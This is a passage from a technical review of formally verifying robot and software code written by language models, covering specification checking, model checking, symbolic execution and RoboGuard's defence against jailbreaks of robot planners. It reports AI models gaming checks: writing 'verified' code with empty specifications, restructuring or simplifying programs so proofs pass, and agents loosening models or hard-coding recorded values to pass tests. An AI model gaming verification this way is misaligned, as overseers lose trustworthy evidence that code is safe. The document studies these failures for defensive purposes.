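Councilman and colleagues maintain that only the user can confirm a specification, because nobody else knows what the user wanted. Their system, Astrogator, is meant to show the user a formal query that reads almost like English. For a request to copy every .war file in the remote machine's /tmp folder to the /backup folder of the controlling machine, the query is:

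```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The query is itself the specification, so the verifier uses the same text that the user reads. If a language model had paraphrased an LTL formula for the user, the paraphrase could match what the user meant even if the formula didn't.

The query language also leaves out details that a user cannot judge. To install the Python package numpy on one kind of Linux system, a program has to request "python3-numpy", and a user might easily approve the wrong name. So the query contains only "numpy", and a small database that the researchers built by hand supplies the exact name.

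To test the Astrogator verifier, the researchers collected 1,260 programs from six language models for 21 tasks. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Some of its mistakes came from queries that were easy to read but incomplete. For example, one task was to create a file if it did not already exist. Astrogator accepted several programs that overwrote an existing file because the query did not specify what should happen to one.

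These results don't show whether users would notice a wrong query, because the researchers wrote all the queries themselves and no users took part. The researchers expect the approach to suit narrow languages better than general ones like Python. A language for a robot with eight skills and a map of named rooms seems narrow enough. A nurse could probably check the sentence "after the isolation ward, never enter the kitchen until disinfected" more reliably than the formula G(ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected)), but that also needs testing.

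### Requests that are clear and unsafe

Confirmation would not have helped with one of the farm missions. A farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row, his rough estimate of the length of his field, which measures about 285 by 275 feet. The planner had these dimensions but still produced a mission that would take the robot out of the field. The mission matched what the farmer asked for, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that it could have put the robot in a dangerous position. Their results for the farmers' requests include a mission that begins by planting 300 feet of long beans, with five successes out of five.

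The missing rule is G inside_field, which means the robot must always stay inside the field. It should apply no matter what anyone requests. The planner could not have produced this rule, because co-safe formulas cannot express "always". Checking it would also require a model that includes distances, not only a sequence of actions. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a system needs constraints that apply to every mission.

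To check a plan against a general rule stated in words, a checker needs a version of the rule specific to the building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to produce this version from the robot's map. They gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The map lists regions, objects and people, and how they connect. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes LTL formulas about specific actions, such as G ¬goto(region_2) if region 2 is a construction site. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so malicious instructions can't influence the formulas it writes. An algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the combined formula and replaces the plan if it fails.

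The researchers tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They used seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The strongest prepared attack made the unprotected robot's planner comply with the harmful task 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. RoboGuard still allowed all ten safe tasks.

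Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formula. The remaining failures therefore come from the formula. To write the right formula in some tests, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step before writing the formula, successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on the map being accurate. In a trial where the robot was told to find and hit someone, the map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard added a rule about that person only after the robot detected them. If the robot had failed to detect them, RoboGuard would have had no rule to enforce.

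### Building rules from a library of hazards

Three rules can't cover everything that might go wrong in a home. SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, starts with a systematic search for hazards. A language model analyzes the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person being served. At each level it checks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for "consequential" ones, where the action is safe but its result is not, such as a box left on the stairs. It also lists important missing facts, such as the person's age.

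SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library. The researchers wrote the first templates themselves, drawing on ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. They borrowed its general approach and did not encode the whole standard. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, then decide what happens to the command:

- If a severe hazard can't be prevented, as with an order to throw a knife at someone, SafeGate rejects the command.
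- If an important fact is missing, or it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, SafeGate asks the user.
- If no template fits a hazard, SafeGate stops and requests a new template.
- Otherwise it authorises the command and fills in the templates to produce a contract.

For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the contract might contain an invariant that the cup stays upright, a guard that allows the handover only once the daughter is seated, and an abort condition that stops everything if someone comes too close to the moving cup. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a runtime monitor applies the contract during execution.

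The main experiment used 230 commands, labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two general language models and with their own runs of SELP and RoboGuard, neither of which can ask the user a question.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands referred to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
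| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

SafeGate is clearly better than the others at separating safe commands from unsafe ones. The comparison with SELP is a little unfair, because SELP enforces the constraints stated in a command and assumes that the command is safe. RoboGuard's 39% is far worse than its results against jailbreaks, presumably because the rules it was given don't cover many of these hazards. SafeGate is weak on ambiguous commands, shown in the last column. The researchers define the right response as asking for more information, but SafeGate asked in only 28.3% of these cases and decided the rest by itself.

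All these figures measure the decision to accept a command, not whether the contracts were right or whether the check on the plan caught unsafe plans. The researchers tried those parts on a real robot but report no numbers. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator test, but every task was hazardous, so a system that rejected every command would have done equally well.

Obi and colleagues object to hand-written constraints because they catch only what an engineer thought to check. SafeGate reduces this problem without removing it. It detects a missing template and stops, but its fixed rules act only on hazards the language model has identified. If the model fails to identify a hazard, the command goes through without a rule against it.

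### Checks that pass without constraining the program

A specification can also require nothing. Suppose the rule for the delivery robot is G(pedestrian → X ¬drive), but the model of the program uses the name "person" for the same proposition. Nothing in the model ever makes "pedestrian" true, so every program passes, including the faulty loop that drives at people. Such a pass is vacuous, meaning that part of the formula has no effect on the outcome.

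*LASA* (2025), a paper about verifying chips, explains the standard test, which goes back to work by Kupferman and Vardi. The test replaces one part of the formula with "true", then with "false", and checks the program against both versions. If the program passes both, that part made no difference. In the example, replacing X ¬drive with "true" gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with "false" gives G(pedestrian → false), which means that a pedestrian never appears. The program also passes this version, so its original pass was vacuous. With the correct name, the repaired loop fails G(person → false) because a person can appear, which shows that the rule was actually tested.

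The same test detects a robot that never moves. Replacing "person" with "true" in G(person → X ¬drive) gives G X ¬drive, which forbids driving at any step after the first. A motionless robot satisfies this formula too, so it satisfies the original whether or not a person is present. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run vacuity tests routinely.

A missing bracket can change the meaning of a formal specification. In SELP's opening example, a drone that visits the green room may afterwards visit the purple room or the blue room, but not both. The printed formula begins G green_room → …, which by the usual conventions applies only if the drone is in the green room at every step. The drone has several other rooms to visit, so the rule never applies. The bracket was probably lost in print, since the plan shown obeys the intended rule, G(green_room → …). Both versions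 are grammatical, so a checker would accept either.

A formal clause can translate a sentence faithfully and still apply to nothing. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reports that 12 of 113 formal clauses about who may access which data applied to no request. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers", and three independent translations all rendered it correctly, but all 16 private receivers in the model were unregistered. A reviewer comparing the formula with the sentence would not find this problem, because the mismatch is between the sentence and the model.

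Contradictory assumptions make every rule pass. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalised mathematical statement that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, although its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. An engineer can run a similar check on a robot's environment model. If the model assumes both that the corridor is always clear and that a person eventually appears in it, no trace satisfies the model, so none can violate a rule. Checking an impossible rule, such as G false, exposes the contradiction because the rule passes when it should fail.

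In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much verified code from language models has a meaningful specification. They studied ordinary programs, not robot programs, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can have postconditions, statements about its result that the verifier must prove. They checked whether the verifier accepted each program, whether the program had any postconditions, and whether a postcondition referred to something defined in a separate specification file.

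They rebuilt an existing system for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it ten times on each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
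| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, nearly 95% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. The verifier had proved other properties, such as termination, but not that the programs compute the right answer. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied it. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the system.

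The 1.9% in the last row is the share of programs that follow a particular convention, in which the postcondition refers to a separate file. As the researchers point out, a postcondition can be meaningful without doing this. One that does refer to a separate file is still worthless if the definition there is simply "true". The row above is therefore better evidence that little was specified.

Their second experiment used their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions are not tied to the specification. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of exercises in the language Rust, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for another set. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and others from weak specifications. In one example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification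 requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

Running a specification on examples can reveal such weaknesses. The specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. "Not negative" fails this check because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied a set of checks, including this one, to 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, and only 535 (41%) passed.

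Robot specifications can be tested the same way, with traces as the examples. For the delivery robot, the formula should accept the trace in which the person leaves and the robot drives on, and reject the one in which the person stays and the robot drives anyway. G(pedestrian → X ¬drive) accepts both, so the test reveals the misnamed proposition before anyone relies on the check.

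## Turning generated code into a model that can be checked

A model checker examines an automaton that is supposed to behave like the program, not the program itself, so even a perfect specification is of little use if the automaton is wrong. The delivery loop's three states were easy to draw by hand, but a robot that gets a new program for every errand needs software to build the automaton. Yang and colleagues use an algorithm they call Exe2FSA (FSA stands for finite-state automaton). An earlier method, from *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022), built automata from a language model's description of a task instead of from code.

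### How Exe2FSA builds an automaton

Exe2FSA starts with a standard parser, which turns the program into a syntax tree. The tree shows which statements belong inside which others. For the faulty delivery loop, it looks like this:

```
while True
├── if person_ahead()
│   └── stop()
└── drive()
```

Fixed rules then turn each part of the tree into a small automaton, and the algorithm joins the pieces. Four rules are enough for this loop:

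- A skill call becomes a state. Its label is the matching proposition, so the state for `stop()` has the label "stop command issued".
- "If σ, do A, else B" becomes a state with two exits, one to A if the condition σ is true and one to B if it is false. Without an "else", the second exit leads to whatever follows the `if`.
- "While σ, do A" leads into A if σ is true and past the loop if it is false. The end of A leads back to the test.
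- When one statement follows another, the end of the first leads to the start of the second.

The `if` gives two states: "look", where the program calls `person_ahead()`, and "stop". Look leads to stop if a person is ahead. The next statement is `drive()`, so look leads to a new state, "drive", if nobody is ahead, and stop always leads there. The `while` rule then adds a transition from drive back to look. Nothing leads out of the loop because its condition is always `True`.

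| From | Condition | To, in the faulty loop | To, in the repaired loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| look | person ahead | stop | stop |
| look | nobody ahead | drive | drive |
| stop | none | drive | look |
| drive | none | look | look |

The start of the program and `while True` call no skill, so they get no states here. The published algorithm, however, creates an unlabelled state at the start of each block it processes. If such a state came between look and drive and took up a step, the repaired loop would break the next-step rule, as it did with the added announcement.

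The algorithm's output does not yet include the robot's surroundings, in which any combination of sensor readings can follow any other. A combined state (p, q) pairs a program state p with a combination of sensor readings q. It leads to (p′, q′) if the program moves from p to p′ when the readings are q and the surroundings can move from q to q′. Each of the delivery loop's six combined states has two successors, which makes 12 transitions. With five yes-or-no sensors instead of one, the same loop would have 96 combined states and 3,072 transitions.

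### Extra runs and missing runs

A translation is sound if every sequence of skill calls that the program can make is among the traces of the combined model. If all those traces obey a rule, then so do all the program's runs. Yang and colleagues state soundness as a requirement but do not prove that their translation rules meet it.

Runs that the program can't produce never cause a false pass, but they can cause false alarms, as in the crude model that ignored the answer from `person_ahead()`. A subtler case is this version of the repaired loop:

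```
while True:
    clear = not person_ahead()
    if clear:
        drive()
    else:
        stop()
```

The program is just as safe as before. But if the translator ignores assignments, it has no record of what `clear` means, so it conservatively lets the program take either branch after any reading. The model then contains a run in which the robot sees a person and drives, and the checker rejects a correct program. Yang and colleagues omit assignments from the automata they print because the assignments are irrelevant to their specification. Here the assignment is relevant, so the translator has to store the value of `clear` in the program's state, which at most doubles the number of states.

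Missing runs are more dangerous. Suppose the language model adds some error handling:

```
try:
    clear = not person_ahead()
except CameraError:
    clear = True
```

If the camera fails, the program treats the way as clear and drives. A translator that keeps the `try` block and skips the `except` block produces the same automaton as it does for the safe loop. The program therefore passes the check, although it will drive at a person if the camera fails while someone is ahead. A sound model needs a second transition from the call to `person_ahead()` that leads to the error handler and can be taken even when someone is ahead.

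Read literally, the pseudocode for Exe2FSA joins each new piece of the automaton to the first state of the previous piece instead of the last. For the faulty delivery loop, this adds an impossible run, in which the robot sees a person and drives without stopping, and may leave out the real one, in which the robot stops and then drives. In the counterexample that Yang and colleagues report for the Jackal, the robot stops and then drives, so their software presumably joins the pieces correctly.

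### Code that is hard to translate

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses the same translation and includes a program for a four-legged robot that poses several difficulties. The robot should walk 9 metres forward and then 1 metre to the right. It walks forward at 0.5 metres per second, looking for obstacles every tenth of a second, until a variable called `elapsed` reaches 18 seconds. An exact model needs a separate copy of the loop's states for each of about 180 values of `elapsed`. A smaller model lets the loop end after any number of rounds. The extra runs this allows don't affect a rule against walking forward right after detecting an obstacle, but they would cause a rule that the robot must reach the entrance to fail.

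Numbers also determine what a command means. The program calls `Move(forward_speed, 0.0, 0.0)`, and an earlier line sets `forward_speed` to 0.5. If that value were zero, the same call would stop the robot. A translator that has not kept the value must allow for both moving and stopping.

One line of this program calls `math.abs`, a function that Python does not have. As printed, the program would crash after the first 9 metres, with the robot standing still. The researchers show the robot completing the task, so they presumably ran a corrected version. Because a crash like this only cuts a run short, it can't make a program break a rule that forbids a command, but it can make it break a rule that requires a response, such as stopping right after seeing a person. A crash may also leave a robot moving. The drone in the same paper, for example, keeps its last velocity until the next command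 arrives.

A finite automaton cannot represent recursion, where a function calls itself, unless its depth is limited. For example, a search function might call itself for each neighbouring room. To return, the program has to store every room it came through, and that list can grow without limit. A translator can cut the search off at a fixed depth, such as five rooms, but this loses the longer runs. It can instead let each call return to any place in the code that might have made it, which keeps all the real runs but adds many impossible ones.

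If a program calls an imported function such as `follow_wall()`, the translator may not be able to analyze the function's code. To be safe, the model must then allow the function to issue any commands in any order, which makes almost every useful rule fail. An engineer can instead write a description of what the function may do, but the proof then depends on that description.

When a program uses threads or callbacks, its statements don't necessarily run in the order they are written. The line `on_path_clear(drive)` registers `drive` to be called whenever the path becomes clear. The four rules would treat it as an ordinary call that happens once, but a delayed "path clear" message could trigger `drive` just after the main loop has detected a person. A sound model has to allow the callback between any two steps of the main program. Two threads with three calls each can run in 20 different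 orders, and two with ten calls each can run in 184,756. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well AI models write formal models of operating systems and other complex software, and the simplest system in it is a lock for concurrent threads.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't handle structures they weren't built for, but don't explain what happens to a program that contains one. As printed, the algorithm goes into an unfamiliar structure and joins its parts in sequence. In the resulting model of a `try` block, the error handler would run after every successful attempt and never when an attempt fails.

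### Restricting the language

One remedy is to forbid the difficult code. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write controllers in a restricted form of Java. Each controller has a small set of modes, such as moving and turning, and a single function that decides what to do next. That function must be a two-level `if`, first on the current mode and then on the conditions for leaving it. Translated into Python, a delivery robot's controller might look like this:

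```
if mode == MOVING:
    if person:
        mode = STOPPED
elif mode == STOPPED:
    if not person:
        mode = MOVING
```

Each inner branch becomes one transition in the state machine. The first goes from "moving" to "stopped" if a person is ahead. The rules ban several compact Java constructs, including short unnamed functions and one-line conditionals, because the translator can't recognise a state machine in them. A separate tool reports any line that breaks the rules.

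Wei and colleagues tried this on a small ground robot, a robot that searches for chemical leaks and a safety controller for an underwater vehicle. They ran each case five times and returned any errors to the language model. The translation never failed, and all 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. None of 30 separate attempts made without feedback passed.

That zero doesn't measure how often the code was unsafe, because all ten attempts for the chemical robot failed to compile and all ten for the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word. One verifier also flagged harmless code. The chemical robot's controller had an empty block for its final mode, where it has nothing left to do, so the language model had to add a transition from that mode to itself.

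Restricting the language makes a correct translation easier but doesn't prove that the translation is correct. Wei and colleagues use a script to confirm that the same code always gives the same model, but they say this does not establish that the model means the same as the code. To keep the model finite for one of their checkers, they limit variables that act as flags to the values 0 and 1. This is fine for a real flag, but if a retry counter were limited this way, the model would omit every run in which the counter reaches 2. They do not support hybrid models, which combine a program with continuous motion, and they support only very limited data sharing between parts that run at the same time.

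A purpose-built language can exclude even more. Councilman and colleagues point out that many such languages cannot express every possible computation, which makes programs in them easier to verify. VeBot has its own robot language, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm planner converts missions into Promela, SPIN's input language. However, the language model can write only what the designers allowed for. This seems a minor limitation for a robot that runs errands with eight skills.

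### Having a language model write the formal model

A language model can also do the translation. It can handle almost any code, but no fixed rules ensure that the translation preserves every possible run of the program. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, using Model-Bench, a benchmark of 400 short Python programs from three collections of programming exercises. Language models translated each program into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and transitions, and the model checker TLC checked the result. The language models received two worked examples and could correct their mistakes after an error message.

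| DeepSeek-V3, the best model tested | Original Python | Python rewritten as a state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by TLC on the first sample | 51.75% | 43.50% |
| Accepted within three samples | 66.25% | 56.00% |
| Average similarity to a reference model | 49.55% | 68.54% |

Similarity is the share of the reference model's states that also appear in the generated model. Chen and colleagues calculated it only for models that TLC accepted, and call it a compromise because fully comparing a program with a model is difficult. Even so, a figure near 50% is a bad sign for soundness, since a state missing from the generated model means some runs are missing too.

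The right-hand column gives the results when software first rewrote each program as an explicit state machine. Similarity went up and acceptance went down. Chen and colleagues suggest this was partly because language models had been passing TLC's checks by completely restructuring the program, which the rewriting made less common. If so, some of the original successes were correct models of a different program. Other errors were simple omissions, such as leaving out a call that converts text to lower case. In a model of a robot program, a similar error could omit the call that makes the robot drive.

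Model-Bench also leaves out most of the hard cases. The researchers began with 683 programs and removed any that used libraries other than two basic ones. They had a language model rewrite recursion, classes and other awkward features, and dropped the programs where this failed. However, DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and a current model would very likely do much better.

A better model may still change the program to make it easier to verify. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to translate ten Python programs into the language of a verification tool, with up to ten attempts each. Nine of the programs ended with a proof. For a search program, the language model first tried to translate Python's decimal numbers and then replaced them with integers, so the proof doesn't cover a list of distances such as 0.8 and 1.2 metres. For a program that adds up a list,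 it replaced the loop with a recursive function. The sum may well be the same, but the proof covers the recursive function rather than the loop that will run.

One way to test such a model is to record runs of the real program and check whether the model can reproduce them, which applies the soundness requirement to a sample of runs. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that does this for models written by AI agents. The agents tended to pass the test by loosening the model's conditions or by writing the recorded values directly into it. Loosened conditions allow runs that the real program cannot produce, and one such model led to a report of data loss that the real software would have prevented. Specula therefore also checks for behaviour that the model allows and the code does not. Copied values are worse, because the model may then fit the recorded runs and miss others.

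The language model could instead write the code and the formal model together. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes one project in which a language model produces a C program, a model for the checker NuSMV and a mapping between the two. The mapping is useful because it shows which part of the model represents which part of the code, but the mapping itself must still be checked.

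Wei and colleagues decided against the reverse approach, which starts with the formal model and generates the code from it by fixed rules. Only a few hundred public models exist in their modelling language, compared with hundreds of millions of public Java files, so language models have been trained on very little of it. The code generator would also need its own safety certification.

### Rejecting code outside the rules

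The third remedy is for the translator to reject any program it can't fully translate, or at least leave the affected rules unproved, rather than guess. This is sound only if the translator detects every such case, and an industrial study found that its own translator had missed some.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write Python controllers for hot steel rolling. A heated slab goes through the rollers up to 25 times. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers ran the controllers in a simulator and audited 174 of them. Their translator turns each controller into constraints for the solver Z3, with a variable for each input and a choice between two formulas for each `if`. Z3 then searches for inputs that break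 a rule.

Z3 proved three safety rules for all 174 controllers: never roll the slab thinner than its target, never remove more than the mill allows in one pass, and never request a negative reduction. Each controller receives a list of the reductions allowed at that moment, and the simulator enforces the list. The proof shows that every reduction on the list obeys the three rules, so it hardly depends on what the controller does.

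Another rule did depend on the controller. It requires that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction than a thinner one, if everything else is equal. Here the translator made a serious mistake, which is easier to see in a robot program:

```
speed = 0
speed = choose_speed(distance)
move(speed)
```

If the translator can't translate `choose_speed` and skips that line, keeping the old value, Z3 will prove that the robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second, because in the model the robot never moves. The steel translator kept old values like this. It also skipped any `if` whose condition it couldn't translate, along with any result the controller would have returned there.

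As a result, it falsely proved the thickness rule for 63 controllers and refuted it for another 45 on the same faulty basis. One of the 63 was the best controller, which the translator had reduced to one that always requests zero. With a target of 5 mm, this controller actually removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the thicker slab's excess 2.05 mm can't be removed in one allowed pass, and a more cautious part of the code takes over.

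When the corrected translator described by Siboni and colleagues can't translate an assignment, it treats the variable as unknown from then on instead of guessing its value. If it can't translate a condition, it treats every variable that either branch might change as unknown. It now proves the thickness rule for none of the 174 controllers, so all of them are left to testing. The tests, which use 207 inputs per controller, found violations in 13 controllers but missed the violation in the best one.

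The audit had other faults. For a rule about waiting times, the software compared a fixed formula with itself, and so proved the rule for every controller. After the correction, it proved the rule for 98 controllers and left 76 to testing. Wrong test inputs also made 22 controllers appear to break the rules when they didn't. The researchers found these errors only because they ran the audit on so many controllers, and they conclude that verification tools need tests of their own. Even the corrected proofs cover only runs in which the controller returns a result normally, so crashes are left to testing.

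The best controller also never finished 5 of 42 unusual jobs, a problem that a perfect translation would not have revealed. In one job, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. The largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too small to finish in one pass, so the controller switched to its cautious mode and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the same request until the passes ran out.

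The faulty controller broke none of the three proved rules, and neither would a robot that never moves, because no rule required progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest one that would have caught the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the list allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must request at least 1 mm. They expect to be able to check this rule in the same way as the safety rules because it concerns a single decision.

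## Checking the model, and what to do when the check fails

A translator turns the program into an automaton and joins it to a model of the robot's environment. The check is a search for a run of this combined model that breaks the rule.

### Searching for a bad run

The delivery robot's rule, G(person → X ¬drive), relates each step to the one before it, so the checker has to keep track of whether a person was ahead at the previous step. It does this by turning the rule into a small automaton, often called an observer. The observer is "calm" after a step with nobody ahead and "alert" after a step with somebody ahead. If the program issues a drive command while the observer is alert, the observer moves to "violated" and stays there, since no later step can undo the violation.

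The checker runs the program, the surroundings and the observer side by side, and visits the combined states in order of their distance from the start:

| Step | Faulty loop | Repaired loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look with a person, look with nobody | the same |
| 2 | stop or drive, each with a person or with nobody | the same |
| 3 | "stop with a person" leads to drive: violated | only the two "look" states from step 1 |

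The checker stores the state that each state came from, so it can trace the violation in the faulty loop back to the start. The counterexample, in forward order, is person, stop, drive. It is the shortest one because the search had already covered every run of two steps without finding a violation.

In the repaired loop, step 3 leads to no new states. By then the checker has visited all six combined states and followed all 12 transitions, and none of them violated the observer. Longer runs only repeat those transitions, so the rule holds for runs of any length.

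### Twenty sensors

Yang and colleagues use an environment model in which any combination of sensor readings can follow any other. With n true-or-false readings, the model has 2ⁿ states and 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ transitions.

| Readings | Environment states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about a million |
| 20 | about a million | about 1.1 trillion |

This growth is known as state explosion. Yang and colleagues don't run into it because the rules they check involve at most three readings per robot. A hospital robot that also monitors its battery, a lift and a dozen doors would soon have the problem. At one byte each, the transitions for 20 readings would take up a terabyte, not counting the program's own states.

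The easiest fix is to drop any reading that neither the program nor the rule uses. If the program branches on all 20 readings, the checker needs a more compact way to store the model.

Symbolic model checking stores formulas that describe whole sets of states. With 20 readings, the formula stop ∧ person covers 524,288 combined states. The trillion transitions also need only a short formula, because "any reading may follow any other" puts no condition on the next reading. For the faulty loop, the checker starts from the set "look", computes in one operation that "stop" and "drive" can follow, and then finds that stop ∧ person leads to drive. NuSMV, the checker Yang and colleagues use, works this way. The method doesn't always help, because the formulas can become enormous, especially if the program does arithmetic on several quantities.

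Bounded model checking limits the length of the runs instead. The tool writes out k copies of the program's variables, one per step, and uses a solver to check whether any run of at most k steps breaks the rule. If the solver finds none, longer runs may still break it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) states this limit explicitly in its soundness theorem. The faulty delivery loop, for example, passes with a bound of two steps but fails with a bound of three.

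Faults can also lie much deeper. Suppose the language model adds a way out for a robot that has waited too long:

```
blocked = 0
while True:
    if person_ahead() and blocked < 30:
        stop()
        blocked = blocked + 1
    else:
        drive()
        blocked = 0
```

If a person stays in the way through 30 stops, the robot drives at them on step 62. A bounded check of 50 steps passes this program, but an unbounded model checker finds the fault easily because `blocked` takes only 31 values.

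A bounded check amounts to a full proof if the bound is large enough. All six combined states of the repaired loop appear within two steps, so any violation would have to appear by the third, and a bound of three is enough. For a large program, a sufficient bound is often hard to work out.

### Symbolic execution of a speed limit

Distances and speeds take too many values to list, which is where SMT solvers come in. Suppose the rule allows at most 0.3 metres per second within one metre of a person, and the program contains these lines:

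```
speed = 0.8
if distance < 2:
    speed = 0.4 * distance
if carrying_load():
    speed = speed - 0.2
drive(speed)
```

Symbolic execution runs the code with a symbol, d, in place of the distance. As *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains, one symbolic run stands for a set of ordinary runs. At each `if`, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. It then gives the solver each path's conditions together with a violation of the rule, here d ≤ 1 and a speed above 0.3.

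| Path | Speed | Can it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 2, no load | 0.8 | No, because d ≥ 2 contradicts d ≤ 1 |
| d ≥ 2, load | 0.6 | No, for the same reason |
| d < 2, no load | 0.4d | Yes, for example at d = 0.9, with a speed of 0.36 |
| d < 2, load | 0.4d − 0.2 | No, because the speed is at most 0.2 within one metre |

Testing the robot only on deliveries, while it carries a parcel, would miss the fault. Changing 0.4 to 0.3 removes it. The constraints then contradict each other on all four paths, which proves that the rule holds for every distance.

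With the repaired code, a loaded robot 0.3 metres from a person gets a speed of 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11, so it reverses, possibly into someone behind it. The proof is still correct because the rule sets only an upper limit on speed.

The number of paths can double with every `if`, so 20 `if` statements can give more than a million paths. A loop is worse, because each possible number of iterations is a separate path.

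### Proof from contracts

Deductive verification deals with loops by induction. Every function has a contract: a precondition, which must hold when the program calls the function, and a postcondition, which holds when the function returns. For each loop, someone also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Suppose the contract for `drive` has the precondition speed ≤ 0.3, and the program speeds up gently:

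```
speed = 0
step = 0.15
while not at_goal():
    speed = speed + step
    step = step / 2
    drive(speed)
```

The speed goes 0.15, 0.225, 0.2625 and so on, and never exceeds 0.3. The obvious invariant, speed ≤ 0.3, is true but doesn't work. A round that began with speed 0.3 and step 0.15 would reach 0.45, and nothing in the invariant rules out such a round, so the verifier can't complete the proof. A better invariant is speed + 2 × step = 0.3, with step never negative:

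- Before the loop, 0 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.3.
- Each round adds step to speed and then halves step. The new sum is (speed + step) + 2 × (step / 2), which equals the old one.
- Therefore speed = 0.3 − 2 × step, which is at most 0.3, and every call to `drive` meets its precondition.

A solver can confirm each line instantly, and together the lines cover any number of rounds, at least in exact arithmetic. Finding the invariant is the hard part. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that most software developers have never encountered the logic that such annotations require. It also reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

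Language models are well suited to writing invariants and proofs, because a wrong guess does no harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. The contract lacks this protection, because a model that is also allowed to edit the precondition of `drive` can change 0.3 to 3 and make the proof easy. *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 4)* (Electronic Design, 2026) describes a demonstration rover with contracts written in SPARK, a language built for proof.

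### Proved, refuted, unknown

All these tools give one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No run in the model breaks the rule | The model omits real runs, or the rule is too weak |
| Refuted | At least one run in the model breaks the rule | The real program may be unable to produce that run |
| Unknown | The tool reached no answer | Anything |

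"Unknown" usually means that the tool ran out of time or memory, or reached code or arithmetic it can't handle. For a robot that is about to move, this result should count as a failure, or at best as a reason to try a weaker check such as testing, even though the tool found no violation.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that uses language models to prepare C code for a bounded checker. It reports a result as inconclusive if the checker times out, hits an error, or succeeds without having checked any conditions. Its best verdict, "verified clean", applies only up to the chosen bound and under the stated assumptions.

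### The right turn and the backpack

Yang and colleagues checked the two right-turn programs for the outdoor Jackal, then ran both. In the runs they show, the program that failed the check published a velocity with a pedestrian in view, and the one that passed completed the turn safely. One run of each illustrates the fault well but is not enough to estimate how often it would occur.

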